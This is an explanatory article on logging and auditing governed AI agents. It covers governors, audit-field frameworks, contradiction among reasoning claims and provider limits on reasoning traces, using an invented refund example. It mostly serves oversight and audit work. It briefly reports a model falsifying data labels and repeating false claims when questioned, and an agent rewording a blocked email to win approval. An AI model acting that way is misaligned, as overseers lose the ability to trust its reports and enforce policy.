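# Logging and auditing governed AI agents: reasoning traces, governance decisions and contradiction metrics

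## Governed agents and the records they leave

A governed AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as databases, email or payment systems, while a second component, the governor, decides whether each proposed step may proceed. The governor may consist of written rules, a classifier, another model or a person, and it can allow a step, block it, revise it or escalate it to someone with more authority. Logging means recording what the agent and the governor do as they do it. Auditing means later reconstructing their behaviour from those records and judging it against the rules in force at the time. Because auditors work mostly from these records, decisions about what to log limit what they can later establish.

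### The agent, the governor and the policy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent, and uses the term for an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* also requires the language model itself to manage the workflow, choosing which tool to call next and recognising when the task is complete. This excludes chatbots that answer single questions. The guide gives refund approval as a typical job for an agent, because the exceptions are hard to capture in fixed rules, but it lists large refunds among the actions that should go to a human until confidence in the agent has grown. A governor is needed in this situation, where an agent makes decisions that fixed rules can't fully cover but isn't yet trusted to take every action alone.

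Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, give the arrangement a formal shape. They studied robots and other embodied agents in simulation, but their division of labour carries over to software. The agent proposes an action, a catalogue of capabilities fixes what the system is able to do at all, and the governance layer determines what may happen now. They write the action that actually takes place, E, as

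E = GOV(P, C, Π, Γ, Ω)

where P is the agent's proposal, C the capability it calls on, Π the policies in force, Γ the context (including who has authority) and Ω the latest observations of the running system. The proposal is only one of five inputs. Anyone who later wants to check the governor's decision therefore needs the other four as they stood at that moment, and a log of proposals alone will not supply them.

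A policy is a versioned set of rules that the governor applies. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), a paper from the software vendor APort, gives an example for refunds. The policy's name includes its version number, and each request must include the amount, the currency and a reason code. The policy denies a refund above a set limit, in an unsupported currency or for a reason that is not on the list. A policy of this kind can check only the fields it receives. This one has no field for the delivery date, so it could not enforce a rule about how long ago the goods arrived, and its records would not show whether the refund complied with such a rule. APort's specification also provides for escalation to a human, though its reference software does not yet implement this.

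Safeguards on agents seem to be common. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The traffic also came from a single provider, and nearly half of it was software engineering. The figures show roughly how often safeguards exist but don't measure how well they work.

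### The path of one step

When an agent handles refunds for a shop, a single step runs from the customer's message to the money leaving the account, and the system can make a record at seven points along the way.

1. The customer's request reaches the agent, together with whatever the agent looks up, such as the order and its delivery date. A record can keep these inputs and the source of each.
2. The model generates text as it works towards an action. This text is the reasoning trace, and the system can store it where the model's provider returns it.
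3. The model generates a tool call, which consists of the name of a function (here a payment) and its exact arguments, such as the order number and the amount. A record can keep the call as generated, before anything alters it.
4. The governor receives the call with its context, applies the policy and decides. The decision record belongs here: what the governor had before it, which policy it applied, what it decided and what followed.
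5. If the governor escalates, the run pauses and a person answers. A record can hold the reviewer's identity, the material on the reviewer's screen, the answer and the time.
6. The software around the model, known as the harness, sends the permitted call to the tool. Engineers call this dispatch, and it can have an entry of its own.
7. The payment system changes its state, or fails to, and returns a result that the agent takes into its next step. A record can hold the returned result and, separately, the state of the payment system itself.

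One refund can justify seven entries because a payment may not follow an approval and may still follow a refusal. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested public workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating business processes, by running each one twice on the same content, once with the answer Approve and once with Reject. Of 59 comparable workflows, 55 suppressed the protected action after a rejection and four carried it out. Three of those four (they sent a customer reply, queued a video and published a social media post) never checked whether the answer was Approve or Reject. The fourth followed its rejection branch, which wrote "Approved" into the status field. An entry reading "Reject" therefore does not prove that the action was stopped. The four cases do not establish a failure rate for automation in general, because the researchers picked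 workflows with approval paths they could interpret, and the 95% interval for the share that failed runs from 2.7% to 16.2%.

Approved actions can also fail to run. In CrewAI, a framework for building agents, Deng and colleagues found that 336 of 672 approved actions never ran after a pause because the scheduler no longer counted the step as pending, although the approval stayed on file. The runs repeat 42 source proposals under varied conditions, so the 50% rate reflects the test design. In Google's Agent Development Kit, when a reviewer approved two parallel cancellations in one reply, only one was dispatched, in all three tasks and with each of three models. A log that stopped at the decision would have looked the same for these runs as for successful ones. The researchers therefore compare the decision, the generated call, the dispatch and the change of state, and look for the earliest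 mismatch.

Proposed actions that never ran also need log entries. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked, rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. If the record contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary approved message from a retry that got around the policy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places the check on the tool call and requires an entry for every decision, whether or not the action proceeds. It also calls for the governor to be told whether the instruction came from the person the agent serves or from a document the agent retrieved.

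### Logs, metrics, spans and two kinds of trace

Much of the vocabulary for these records comes from ordinary software engineering. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies common tools for instrumenting software, defines a log as a timestamped message from a component, not necessarily tied to a particular request. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the share of refund proposals that the governor held last week. A span records one operation, with its name, timing and attributes. A distributed trace links the spans that follow one request through several services. Its root span covers the whole request, and the other spans are nested beneath it.

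An execution trace applies the same idea to an agent by linking the records of the operations in one run. For a refund, the root span would cover the whole request, with spans below it for the order lookup, the model call, the governor's check and the wait for the reviewer.

A reasoning trace is the text that a model produces while working towards an answer or action. It differs from an execution trace, which the surrounding software generates and whose timings and arguments are measurements of the run. How far a reasoning trace reflects the real causes of the action must be established by evidence. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses "reasoning trace" differently, for the implicit steps behind an answer, which it infers afterwards. A second copy of the model receives the original prompt and the finished output and generates a plausible path between them. Further checks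 then discard paths that do not fit the parts of the prompt that most influenced the output. The inferred path may help a developer to find a fault, but it is not evidence of what the model wrote during the run, because in this setting the model wrote no reasoning.

### Observing, monitoring and auditing

Observability is the ability to understand a system through the data it emits, without knowing its inner workings. OpenTelemetry stresses that this should include understanding problems nobody foresaw. For agents, Rombaut and colleagues distinguish operational observability, which covers things such as delay, cost and failed calls, from cognitive observability, which covers why the agent chose as it did.

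Monitoring is the narrower task of watching a running system for signs of trouble so that a person or mechanism can step in. In the design of Qin and colleagues, one function reads signals during execution and another determines whether to continue, pause, stop, roll back or hand over to a person. In their simulations, the governance layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions before execution, while the monitor caught 61.3% of the violations that arose once an action was under way. The lower figure mostly reflects the detection sensitivity the researchers assumed, so it does not predict how a real system would perform. Even so, approving an action before it runs is different from monitoring it as it runs.

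Nian and colleagues distinguish three further terms. Accountability is the goal, and a system reaches it when someone can work out whether it broke a rule and who should answer for the breach. Auditability makes this possible and means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence; they break it down into five conditions, each with its own measures. Auditing is the process of using that evidence. Their central thesis, that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable, nearly follows from these definitions. A critic could object that a court may hold a shop liable for a wrongful payment without knowing how it happened. But that liability only settles who pays, not whether the agent, the policy or the reviewer was at fault, which the shop needs to know to prevent a repeat.

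They also argue that observability is not enough. A dashboard with prompts, tool names and response times may be very useful to an engineer but still lack approval events, the caller's identity and any protection against later edits. It could show that a refund went out at a certain minute, but not whether anyone had permitted it.

### Approval before execution, or checks afterwards

An organisation can apply its rules after an agent acts, by inspecting its outputs through scheduled reviews and collected logs. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, calls this supervised execution. In governed execution, a step cannot run until the governor, or a person to whom the governor has escalated, approves it. The distinction predates language models. Qin and colleagues trace it to research on multi-agent systems that contrasted blocking a forbidden action in advance with penalising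 it afterwards.

Governed agents differ in when their checks run. By default, OpenAI's software kit for agents runs its guardrails (automatic checks on inputs and outputs) alongside the agent and raises an error if one fails. A fast, irreversible action could finish before the error arrives, and OpenAI's guide suggests pausing for a check before high-risk functions run. The design in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) scans the agent's generated code for calls to sensitive tools, halts the run when it finds one and resumes only after approval. Operators can make that approval automatic, however, so "approved" in the log does not always mean that a person reviewed the call.

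The argument for approval in advance is that it can prevent what Seck calls silent errors, wrong decisions that the system carries out without flagging them for review. Seck tested a governed design, Cognitive Core, on eleven appeals against health insurers' refusals to authorise treatment. It produced no silent errors, because its mistakes went to human review before execution, while two standard prompting methods produced five or six each. However, the trial was very small, Seck built the system being tested, and the reported score of ten correct out of eleven appears inconsistent with the two wrong answers described in the same summary. The trial is a useful illustration of silent errors but weak evidence of how often a governor prevents them.

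The main drawback of requiring approval in advance is the human attention it takes. Nian and colleagues report that an automatic check with their tool, Aegis, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is little compared with the seconds a model takes to respond. A human reviewer takes far longer, and people tire of being asked. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes from this that good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, but not approving every action. That seems reasonable for editing code, but much less so for payments, where an interruption after the transfer is too late.

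### The refund case

Consider an invented refund agent that works under two rules. P1 permits refunds only within 30 days of delivery. P2 requires human approval for any refund over $200. A customer asks for money back, and the agent's reasoning trace contains six claims, a claim being one statement in a form that allows comparison with others. They appear in this order:

- c1: delivery was on 1 March.
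- c2: the request falls within the 30 days.
- c3: the amount is $240.
- c4: approval is needed.
- c5: the request came on 5 April.
- c6: the refund can be paid without approval.

The agent then proposes the payment. The governor holds it under P2 and passes it to a reviewer, who refuses. No money moves.

The system worked as a control, but its reasoning trace is inconsistent. The time from 1 March to 5 April is 35 days, which does not fit c2, and c6 contradicts c4. The outcome also does not show who noticed what. The governor acted on the amount, and the reviewer's only response was "refused", so the reviewer may have spotted the late request or may never have looked at the dates.

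An auditor who reviews the case a year later faces three questions. What should the system have recorded at each step between the request and the refusal? How should one score the conflicts among the six claims, when one conflict is plain from the wording and another emerges only when someone counts the days? And how should the shop store the record so that the auditor can trust it and the customer's details stay private?

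## What an audit must be able to establish

The auditor who opens the refund file a year later has to reach a verdict, and each part of that verdict rests on something the shop did or did not write down at the time. One can therefore work backwards from the verdict to the fields. Nian and colleagues do this by splitting a defensible verdict into five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c its context, ν the finding under a stated policy (comply or violate), r the component or chain of components responsible, and σ the protection of the evidence against alteration. In the refund case, s is the proposed payment of $240, and c includes the governor's hold and the reviewer's refusal. There are two findings, one for P1 and one for P2. The chain r leads from the payment tool back through the agent to the customer who made the request, and σ is whatever prevents the shop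 from altering the file before the audit.

Each part needs its own condition: action recoverability for s, lifecycle coverage for c, policy checkability for ν, responsibility attribution for r, and evidence integrity for σ.

### Measuring the five conditions

The framework treats a run as a sequence of steps, each with a type, an input, an output, a time and a context such as its approval state. A record is a sequence of entries, and each entry preserves some fields of one or more steps. A field counts as recoverable for a step if any entry preserves it. For example, the amount of a refund is recoverable whether it is in the entry for the tool call or in the governor's entry. The measures compare the actual run with what the record preserves.

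| Condition | Measure | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Action coverage rate | Policy-relevant steps with at least one recoverable field ÷ all policy-relevant steps |
| Action recoverability | Record fidelity | Recoverable needed fields ÷ needed fields, averaged over the covered steps |
| Lifecycle coverage | Lifecycle phase coverage | Phases whose existence and type the record reveals ÷ phases that occurred |
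| Policy checkability | Structural policy decidability rate | Policies for which the record yields "comply" or "violate" ÷ all policies |
| Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness | Policy-relevant steps with a full chain from executor to original requester ÷ all policy-relevant steps |

The needed fields are the smallest set from which an auditor could reconstruct a step's effect on the outside world. A phase is a series of consecutive steps of one kind, such as a retry or a human review. Evidence integrity is graded from unprotected to digitally signed rather than measured as a ratio.

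To illustrate the figures, suppose the shop has an ordinary monitoring dashboard that does not keep the reasoning trace and receives nothing from the payment system. The reviewer answers in a separate chat tool. Four steps in the refund case are relevant to policy.

| Step | Needed fields | Fields in the log | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | order number, delivery date, price, time | order number, time | 2/4 |
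| Payment proposal | function, order number, amount, time | all four | 4/4 |
| Governor's hold | policy version, rule, decision, time | decision, time | 2/4 |
| Reviewer's refusal | reviewer, answer, payment concerned, time | no entry | not covered |

Action coverage is 3/4, or 0.75, and record fidelity is (0.5 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.67. But the policy decidability rate is 0 out of 2, so the auditor cannot answer either of the questions that led them to open the log. The log lacks the delivery date needed to check the 30 days in P1 and the reviewer's answer needed to check the approval that P2 requires. The payment system also sent no entry, so the auditor cannot establish that no money moved.

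Lifecycle phase coverage is also 0.75, since the log misses only the human review. But if the review took three hours and everything else took twenty seconds, that missing phase is almost the whole run. Nian and colleagues therefore add a second measure, gap burden, which is the total length of the unobserved phases, in time or in steps.

Record fidelity averages only over steps that left some entry, so adding entries can lower it. If the shop adds a bare entry for the refusal, with the time but no name, answer or payment, action coverage rises to 1 but fidelity drops to 0.56. Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when its measures reach thresholds that the deployer sets. With a fidelity threshold of 0.6, the shop would have passed before improving its logs and failed afterwards. The framework doesn't specify how high the thresholds should be. The conventions for empty cases also need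 watching, because an organisation with no structural policies gets the maximum score of 1 for decidability.

A larger difficulty is knowing how many relevant steps there were in total. Finding that the log recorded three of four relevant steps requires knowing that there were four. An experimenter who stages a run knows the total, but an auditor a year later does not, and cannot tell from the log how many steps are missing.

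### How one missing field defeats a class of policies

The framework's one formal proposition is that a policy is undecidable from the record if it requires a field that none of the entries that could be relevant to it preserves, no matter how many events the log contains. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, because a policy is decidable only if every field it requires is recoverable. Nian and colleagues say that the result is not deep, though they call it consequential.

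*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, gives a more intuitive proof. It compares two possible histories of a $240 refund that the shop paid. In one, a person approved the refund, and in the other, nobody did. If the record has no approval field, both histories leave the same entries, so any method that reads only the record must return the same answer for both. "Complied" would be wrong if nobody approved the refund, and "violated" would be wrong if someone did, so the only sound answer is that compliance cannot be determined from the record. Adding ten thousand entries about response times and model calls would not change this if those entries were the same in both histories.

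The damage extends to every rule that depends on approval. The same deletion would also defeat a rule that nobody may approve their own refund, or a rule that two people must sign above $1,000. Here is what happens to P2 when the shop deletes the approval field but keeps the amount and the state of the payment system:

| Refund | P2 with the approval field | P2 without it |
|---|---|---|
| $240, refused, not paid (the refund case) | complied | complied, since no money moved |
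| $240, approved, paid | complied | undecidable |
| $240, never approved, paid | violated | undecidable |
| $150, paid | complied | complied, since P2 does not apply |

Two of the four rows are decidable, although the proposition, read literally, makes all four undecidable because approval is among the fields that P2 requires. The proposition holds if "required" means required in the case at hand, which is how earlier work on incomplete logs treats it. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) marks each elementary statement about a log as true, false or unknown. In one of its examples, a hospital may send a patient's information if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has consented. If the log shows consent, an auditor can tell that the disclosure was allowed even if the purpose is unknown.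 The two rows that remain undecidable are the paid refunds above the limit, which an auditor most wants to check.

Even in the first row, the auditor cannot tell a refused payment from an approved payment that never ran without the reviewer's answer. Deng and colleagues found this fault in CrewAI. The shop complied with P2, so the auditor can confirm compliance but not whether the shop's control worked.

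Garg and colleagues describe an algorithm that checks as much of a policy as the log permits and returns only the conditions that need more information, which is more useful than a bare "undecidable". For the paid $240 refund, it would return only the question of whether a person approved it, and the auditor could look for the answer in the chat tool. They applied the method to the 84 clauses on sending information in HIPAA, the American health privacy rule. By their estimate, software could settle every condition in 17 of the clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. Other conditions depend on judgments, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to structural policies, which a machine can check. This excludes a rule that the agent must not mislead customers about their rights, and adding fields to the log would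 not by itself make that rule checkable by machine.

### Telling "did not happen" from "was not recorded"

When an auditor finds a $240 payment with no approval on file, the reviewer may never have approved it, or the approval may have been lost. Zhao gives a similar hypothetical example in which an agent sends an email under a policy that requires prior authorisation. The agent's log names no authorisation, and the authorisation server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The auditor should report the case as "undecidable" rather than as a violation, since the authorisation may have existed, and report the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

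Failed and refused steps are especially easy to lose from a log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the records that coding-agent harnesses wrote about themselves with a separate ledger of everything that passed between harness and model. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends several in one reply, the harness refuses the reply, asks for a single call and saves neither the reply nor its own refusal. Tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, either for this reason or because the harness rejected an argument. Such a record is incomplete even though nothing in it is false. In the shop, the equivalent would be a log that showed one payment proposal, with no sign that the agent had first proposed three.

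Reading the record more closely does not solve this problem. The researchers had another harness leave the model's reply out of the record in 14 runs, then asked two language models whether each record was faithful. One judged 7 of the 14 unfaithful and the other 8, but they also rejected 5 of 13 and 11 of 14 honest records, respectively, so their verdicts gave no information about what was missing.

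One remedy is to mark where each step begins and ends. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, because their coverage measure cannot distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that went unrecorded. They leave this as an open measurement problem. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a similar pattern for individual actions, with one log entry before the action, one after it and one if it fails. An opening entry with no closing entry then shows that a step started and that its outcome is unknown. Adding this pattern to existing code may be laborious. In ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework, Yu found no structured audit trail of actions, and approval code was spread over 17 files, only one of them in the module meant for it. Those counts come from keyword searches in a single framework.

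Another approach ties the log to the governor's decisions. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design and proves that its log gains exactly one entry for each step the governor adjudicates, including refusals and escalations. If a step was not approved, its entry also identifies the rule responsible. A missing entry therefore means that the governor made no decision, but a payment could still have reached the bank by bypassing the governor.

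To rule out omitted actions, the auditor needs a record that the agent and its operators do not write. Zhao shows why with claims about many actions. Suppose a shop claims that a person approved every refund over $200 in April. One $240 refund with no match in a complete approval log refutes the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor must get a full list of April refunds from an independent source, here the payment processor, and match every refund over $200 to an approval. The agent's own log cannot support the claim, even if it is securely signed, because it would look the same whether or not an unlogged refund had been made.

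Zhao's examples are constructed, and the paper reports no test of the method. Dai and colleagues tested the underlying idea by mechanically comparing harness records with the outside ledger, using matching rules fixed in advance. The comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It depends on an honest ledger operator or a copy held by the model's provider, and the tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes. Refunds are easier to audit in one respect, because a payment processor already keeps its own records.

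### The minimum field list

The following list of what a record must contain comes from P1, P2 and the failures above. Standards may use different names for the fields.

| Field | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|
| Run identifier and position in the sequence | Which entries belong together, and does one seem to be missing? |
| Start time, end time and phase of each step | Did the approval come before the payment? Did a step begin and never finish? |
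| Action and exact arguments | What did the agent try to do, to which order and for how much? |
| Facts the policy relies on, with their source | Did the request fall within 30 days of delivery? |
| Policy version, with any exception in force | Which rules applied on that day? |
| Governor's decision and the rule behind it, including blocks | Did the governor allow, block, revise or escalate the step, and why? |
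| Attempt number and link to the previous attempt | Was this a first try, or a reworded retry after a block? |
| Intended route and route taken | Did the agent fall back on another tool, and did the same rules cover it? |
| Reviewer, answer, time and the exact action shown | Did a person approve this payment? |
| Dispatch and outcome, including errors | Did the permitted action run, and did a forbidden one run anyway? |
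| Chain from requester through agents to tool | On whose behalf did the tool act, and where could responsibility lie? |
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | Which system produced the behaviour? |
| Reference to a matching entry in an independent record | Did anything happen that the log omits? |
| Proof of integrity | Has anyone altered the entries since? |

The approval row includes the exact action because a bare "yes" does not show that the reviewer agreed to $240 rather than $24, though no field shows what the reviewer understood. In Zhao's example, a user confirms an email in the agent's chat window, but the server that issues authorisations holds none for that recipient and attachment. The email violates the policy, and the confirmation proves only that someone using that account clicked.

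Fallbacks need a separate row because a change of tool can put an action outside a rule's scope. If the payment tool fails and the agent issues $240 in store credit instead, a policy written for payments may not trigger. The log would show a failed payment and an ordinary credit, and an auditor could tell that the credit replaced the payment only if the log linked the two.

A field that nobody captured is usually lost because, as Nian and colleagues point out, later analysis cannot restore a field that left no trace. They also note that a signature added afterwards protects the record only from that day on. Authorship is a partial exception. They planted a statistical signal in the text generated by each of four to six cooperating agents, and used it to attribute 82% to 87% of the tokens (the units of text a model produces) to the right agent. With all identifiers removed, agent-level attribution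 was only 22% to 24%. The signal has to be in place before the run, and it does not show whether a person approved anything.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) broadly accepts the five conditions but is stricter. It argues that trust should rest on a certificate issued for each action at the moment of decision, and not only on evidence assembled later. For the shop, this would mean finalizing most of the rows above before the money could move.

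### Weighing the framework

The claim that five conditions suffice rests on dividing the verdict into five parts, each of which needs one condition. Nothing outside the framework forces that division. Nian and colleagues consider some candidates for a sixth condition and find a place for each. They put timeliness under policy checkability, where they measure the delay before a violation becomes detectable. They put interpretability largely under record fidelity and treat privacy as a design constraint. These placements are sensible, but almost any new requirement could be fitted under an existing condition in the same way.

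In later work from the same group as Nian and colleagues, Zhao adds independent coverage, approval tied to exact arguments, and a distinction between completeness and integrity. Zhao presents each as a refinement of an existing condition, but under the original scale a log could earn the highest integrity grade while omitting a payment. The later work therefore kept the same five conditions but had to correct how they were measured. Nian and colleagues concede that they have no proof of completeness and have not yet used all five conditions to reach a verdict on a deployed system.

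Their evidence that current systems fall short is also indirect. Agent Audit, the group's own tool for analysing code without running it, reported 617 findings in six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It classed 269 (44%) as critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. The researchers argue that a system with such security flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but they call the count a proxy and do not claim to have measured auditability. The link between security and record-keeping is weaker than they suggest, because a tool may log its commands fully or not at all, whether or not it is secure.

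Only 134 of the 617 findings fell into the tool's highest confidence tier, so 617 should not be read as the number of confirmed defects. When a later version scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic triage set aside 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives, mostly because they reflected how the assistant is meant to handle plugins. That rate may not apply to the six projects. Dai and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a gap. They examined sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Language models made those judgments from the source code. Models from two vendors agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, and neither vendor's model found a framework that passed.

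The main rival framework starts from the organisation instead of the run. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes one chronological record of a model's life, from training data through deployment to incidents. It records human decisions as separate events: approvals, waivers that suspend a control for a limited time or purpose, and attestations that a requirement is met. Each of these events has an owner, a rationale and a scope. Nian and colleagues object that the record follows the life of the model and leaves out tool calls, retries and delegation. This is a fair description of its event types.

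An auditor also needs more than a complete record of the run. If a manager had waived P2 for a holiday sale, an auditor who had that record but not the waiver would report a violation that never took place. If someone had raised the limit from $200 to $300 the week before, the policy version in the run's record would show the new limit, but only the organisation's record would show who changed it and on what authority. The field list above therefore includes exceptions in force as well as the policy version, and an auditor needs both the run's record and the organisation's record to trace those entries to the decisions behind them.

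Ojewale and colleagues also point out that an audit trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another, and that responsibility still depends on interpretation. This matters for the fourth part of the verdict, because a complete chain from requester to tool can be mistaken for an explanation.

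## Recording the reasoning, and how far to trust it

An auditor can settle P1 and P2 from the dates, the amount, the reviewer's answer and the state of the payment system, without reading the agent's reasoning. Those fields do not show why the agent proposed a payment that its own dates ruled out. It may have miscounted the days, never compared the dates, or treated the deadline as flexible, and the shop would fix each fault differently. A reasoning trace could help the shop tell these faults apart, but only if the shop can obtain the trace and it reflects what drove the proposal.

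### Five forms of captured reasoning

A log entry labelled "reasoning" can hold several kinds of material, and they support different checks.

| What the shop keeps | Where it comes from | What an auditor can check | What the auditor cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning trace | A model that the shop runs itself | The exact words, and whether they came before the tool call | Whether the words reflect the causes of the call |
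| Reasoning summary | A provider's model, usually on request | The general line of the reasoning | The original wording, and whatever the summary left out |
| Encrypted block | A provider's model | That the provider returned a block at that step | Anything the block contains |
| Structured output for each step | A form that the agent must fill in before a call | Each stated fact, against the shop's own systems | Reasons that the form does not ask for |
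| Rationale requested afterwards | A new question to the model once the run is over | Whether the account fits the other records | Whether the stated reason played any part in the run |

The full reasoning trace is available mainly from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Developers in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* note that OpenAI's open-weight family, gpt-oss, gives full access to its reasoning text.

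Structured outputs suit the refund case well. The shop could require the agent to fill in a form with the delivery date, the request date, the number of days between them and the refund amount before it can call the payment tool. If the dates were 1 March and 5 April, a few lines of code would calculate 35 days and reject the claim that the request falls within 30. The form is limited evidence of motive, because an agent can fill it in correctly and still have decided to pay for some other reason.

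Asking a model to explain itself after a run gives the weakest evidence, because the model generates the explanation from a transcript and that new text cannot have influenced the run. The answers can also be false or incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, describes a simulated research task set by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and when the evaluators asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. Asking for an explanation in advance changes the model's input and so can change its behaviour, as Rombaut and colleagues point out. They cite research in which accuracy on some tasks fell by as much as 36% when models had to reason step by step.

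### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return

A company that rents its model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google does not receive the full reasoning trace. The providers' developer documentation describes similar arrangements with different defaults.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning trace | Not available | Not available, except from gpt-oss | Not available |
| Readable summary | Off by default on current models | Off by default | Off by default, and sometimes empty when on |
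| Encrypted copy | In every thinking block | On request | In every thought step |
| Count of reasoning tokens | Documented for older models | Yes | Yes |

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the readable text is a summary that a different model writes, and no setting returns the original. On Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models, the text field is empty unless the customer asks for the summary, and a second field contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.6 return the summary by default. Several recent models may refuse prompts that try to get the internal reasoning into the ordinary answer. A shop that uses a form should therefore ask for dates and rules rather than the model's private reasoning.

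OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, describes the same split between a summary that customers must request and an encrypted item that they can pass back but not read. Some customers must also verify their organisation before they can use the summaries. In the guide's example response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so the customer could not log 86% of the model's output as readable text. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for exposing only summaries.

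Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that the company's encrypted field is always present, even when the model reasoned very little. Google requires customers to return the field even at the lowest thinking level. Its presence in a log is therefore no evidence that the model reasoned at length before a payment.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company uses encryption mainly to stop distillation, which is training another model on a stronger model's output. Distillation can copy the stronger model's capabilities without its safeguards. This aim is unrelated to auditing and is reasonable on commercial and safety grounds, but encryption leaves honest deployers, like everyone else, with a block they cannot read.

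Some outsiders get more access. Apollo Research had two days with a version of Astra whose reasoning it could read. It could not read the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so on one measure it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI runs automated monitors over Astra's reasoning and actions, both internally and in customers' tool-using sessions. If a refund shop uses Astra, its governor may therefore work from less evidence than OpenAI's monitors do.

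### Keeping records that the shop cannot read

The shop can prove very little with a stored encrypted block alone. In practice, the customer sends the block back to continue a conversation, and the provider's server decrypts it for the model. Anthropic's server also uses the block to verify that Claude generated the reasoning. An auditor could in principle resend a stored block to see whether the server accepts it, but acceptance would reveal nothing about the contents.

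Even that test depends on conditions that may no longer hold a year later. On four of its recent models, Anthropic allows only the account that created a block, or a linked one, to use it. If an outside auditor resends the block from an unlinked account, the server ignores it and answers without reporting an error. The server also checks that the instructions, tools and earlier messages have not changed since the model produced the block, for all customers on two of those models and for newer accounts on several others. Where this check applies, the request fails if the shop has since deleted the customer's name from those messages to protect privacy. Changing models can also make a block unusable. For example, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read the blocks that either produces.

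Blank fields cause trouble more often. When an auditor finds no reasoning text beside the $240 proposal, the model may have generated none, the shop may not have requested a summary, the provider may have withheld the text, or there may have been a fault. Anthropic sometimes redacts part of the reasoning for safety and returns it under a separate label, and it warns that code which keeps only ordinary thinking blocks will silently lose the redacted ones. In the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a contributor reproduced an error that left OpenAI's summaries empty on three models when customers chose the short format. The other formats still worked.

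The token count resolves part of this. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a field that gives the number of output tokens spent on internal reasoning, and OpenAI and Google report the same quantity. A blank summary with a count of zero means that the model wrote no reasoning. A blank summary with a count of 900 means that it reasoned at length and the shop has no readable record of it. For each model call, the shop should therefore keep:

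- the block exactly as it arrived, with its label;
- the summary setting it had requested;
- the token count;
- the model version and the account.

With these, an auditor can at least distinguish "no reasoning" from "no readable reasoning".

Text that does arrive also needs labels. Several of Anthropic's models write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching. If the shop requests summaries, these updates come back in the same kind of block as reasoning, and the shop cannot tell them apart. When a response stops early, the block may contain a stock sentence about the interruption that the model did not write. An auditor who extracts claims from the log could mistake a status message for a reason or attribute the provider's wording to the agent.

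Summarising creates a harder version of this problem because it can remove an inconsistency from the record. For example, the refund agent's full reasoning might contain both c4 (approval is needed) and c6 (no approval is needed), while the summarising model writes only that the agent considered whether approval applied. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a customer who never sees the original cannot check this.

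### Placing the reasoning beside the actions

Reasoning text becomes more useful when the log connects it to what the software did. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, propose a logging package for agents written in Python that sorts every event into one of three classes:

- Cognitive records hold the prompts, the model's responses and any reasoning that the package can extract, including fields labelled as a plan or a reflection.
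- Operational records hold the agent's method calls, with their start, completion or failure, and their duration.
- Contextual records hold exchanges with outside systems such as databases, web services and files.

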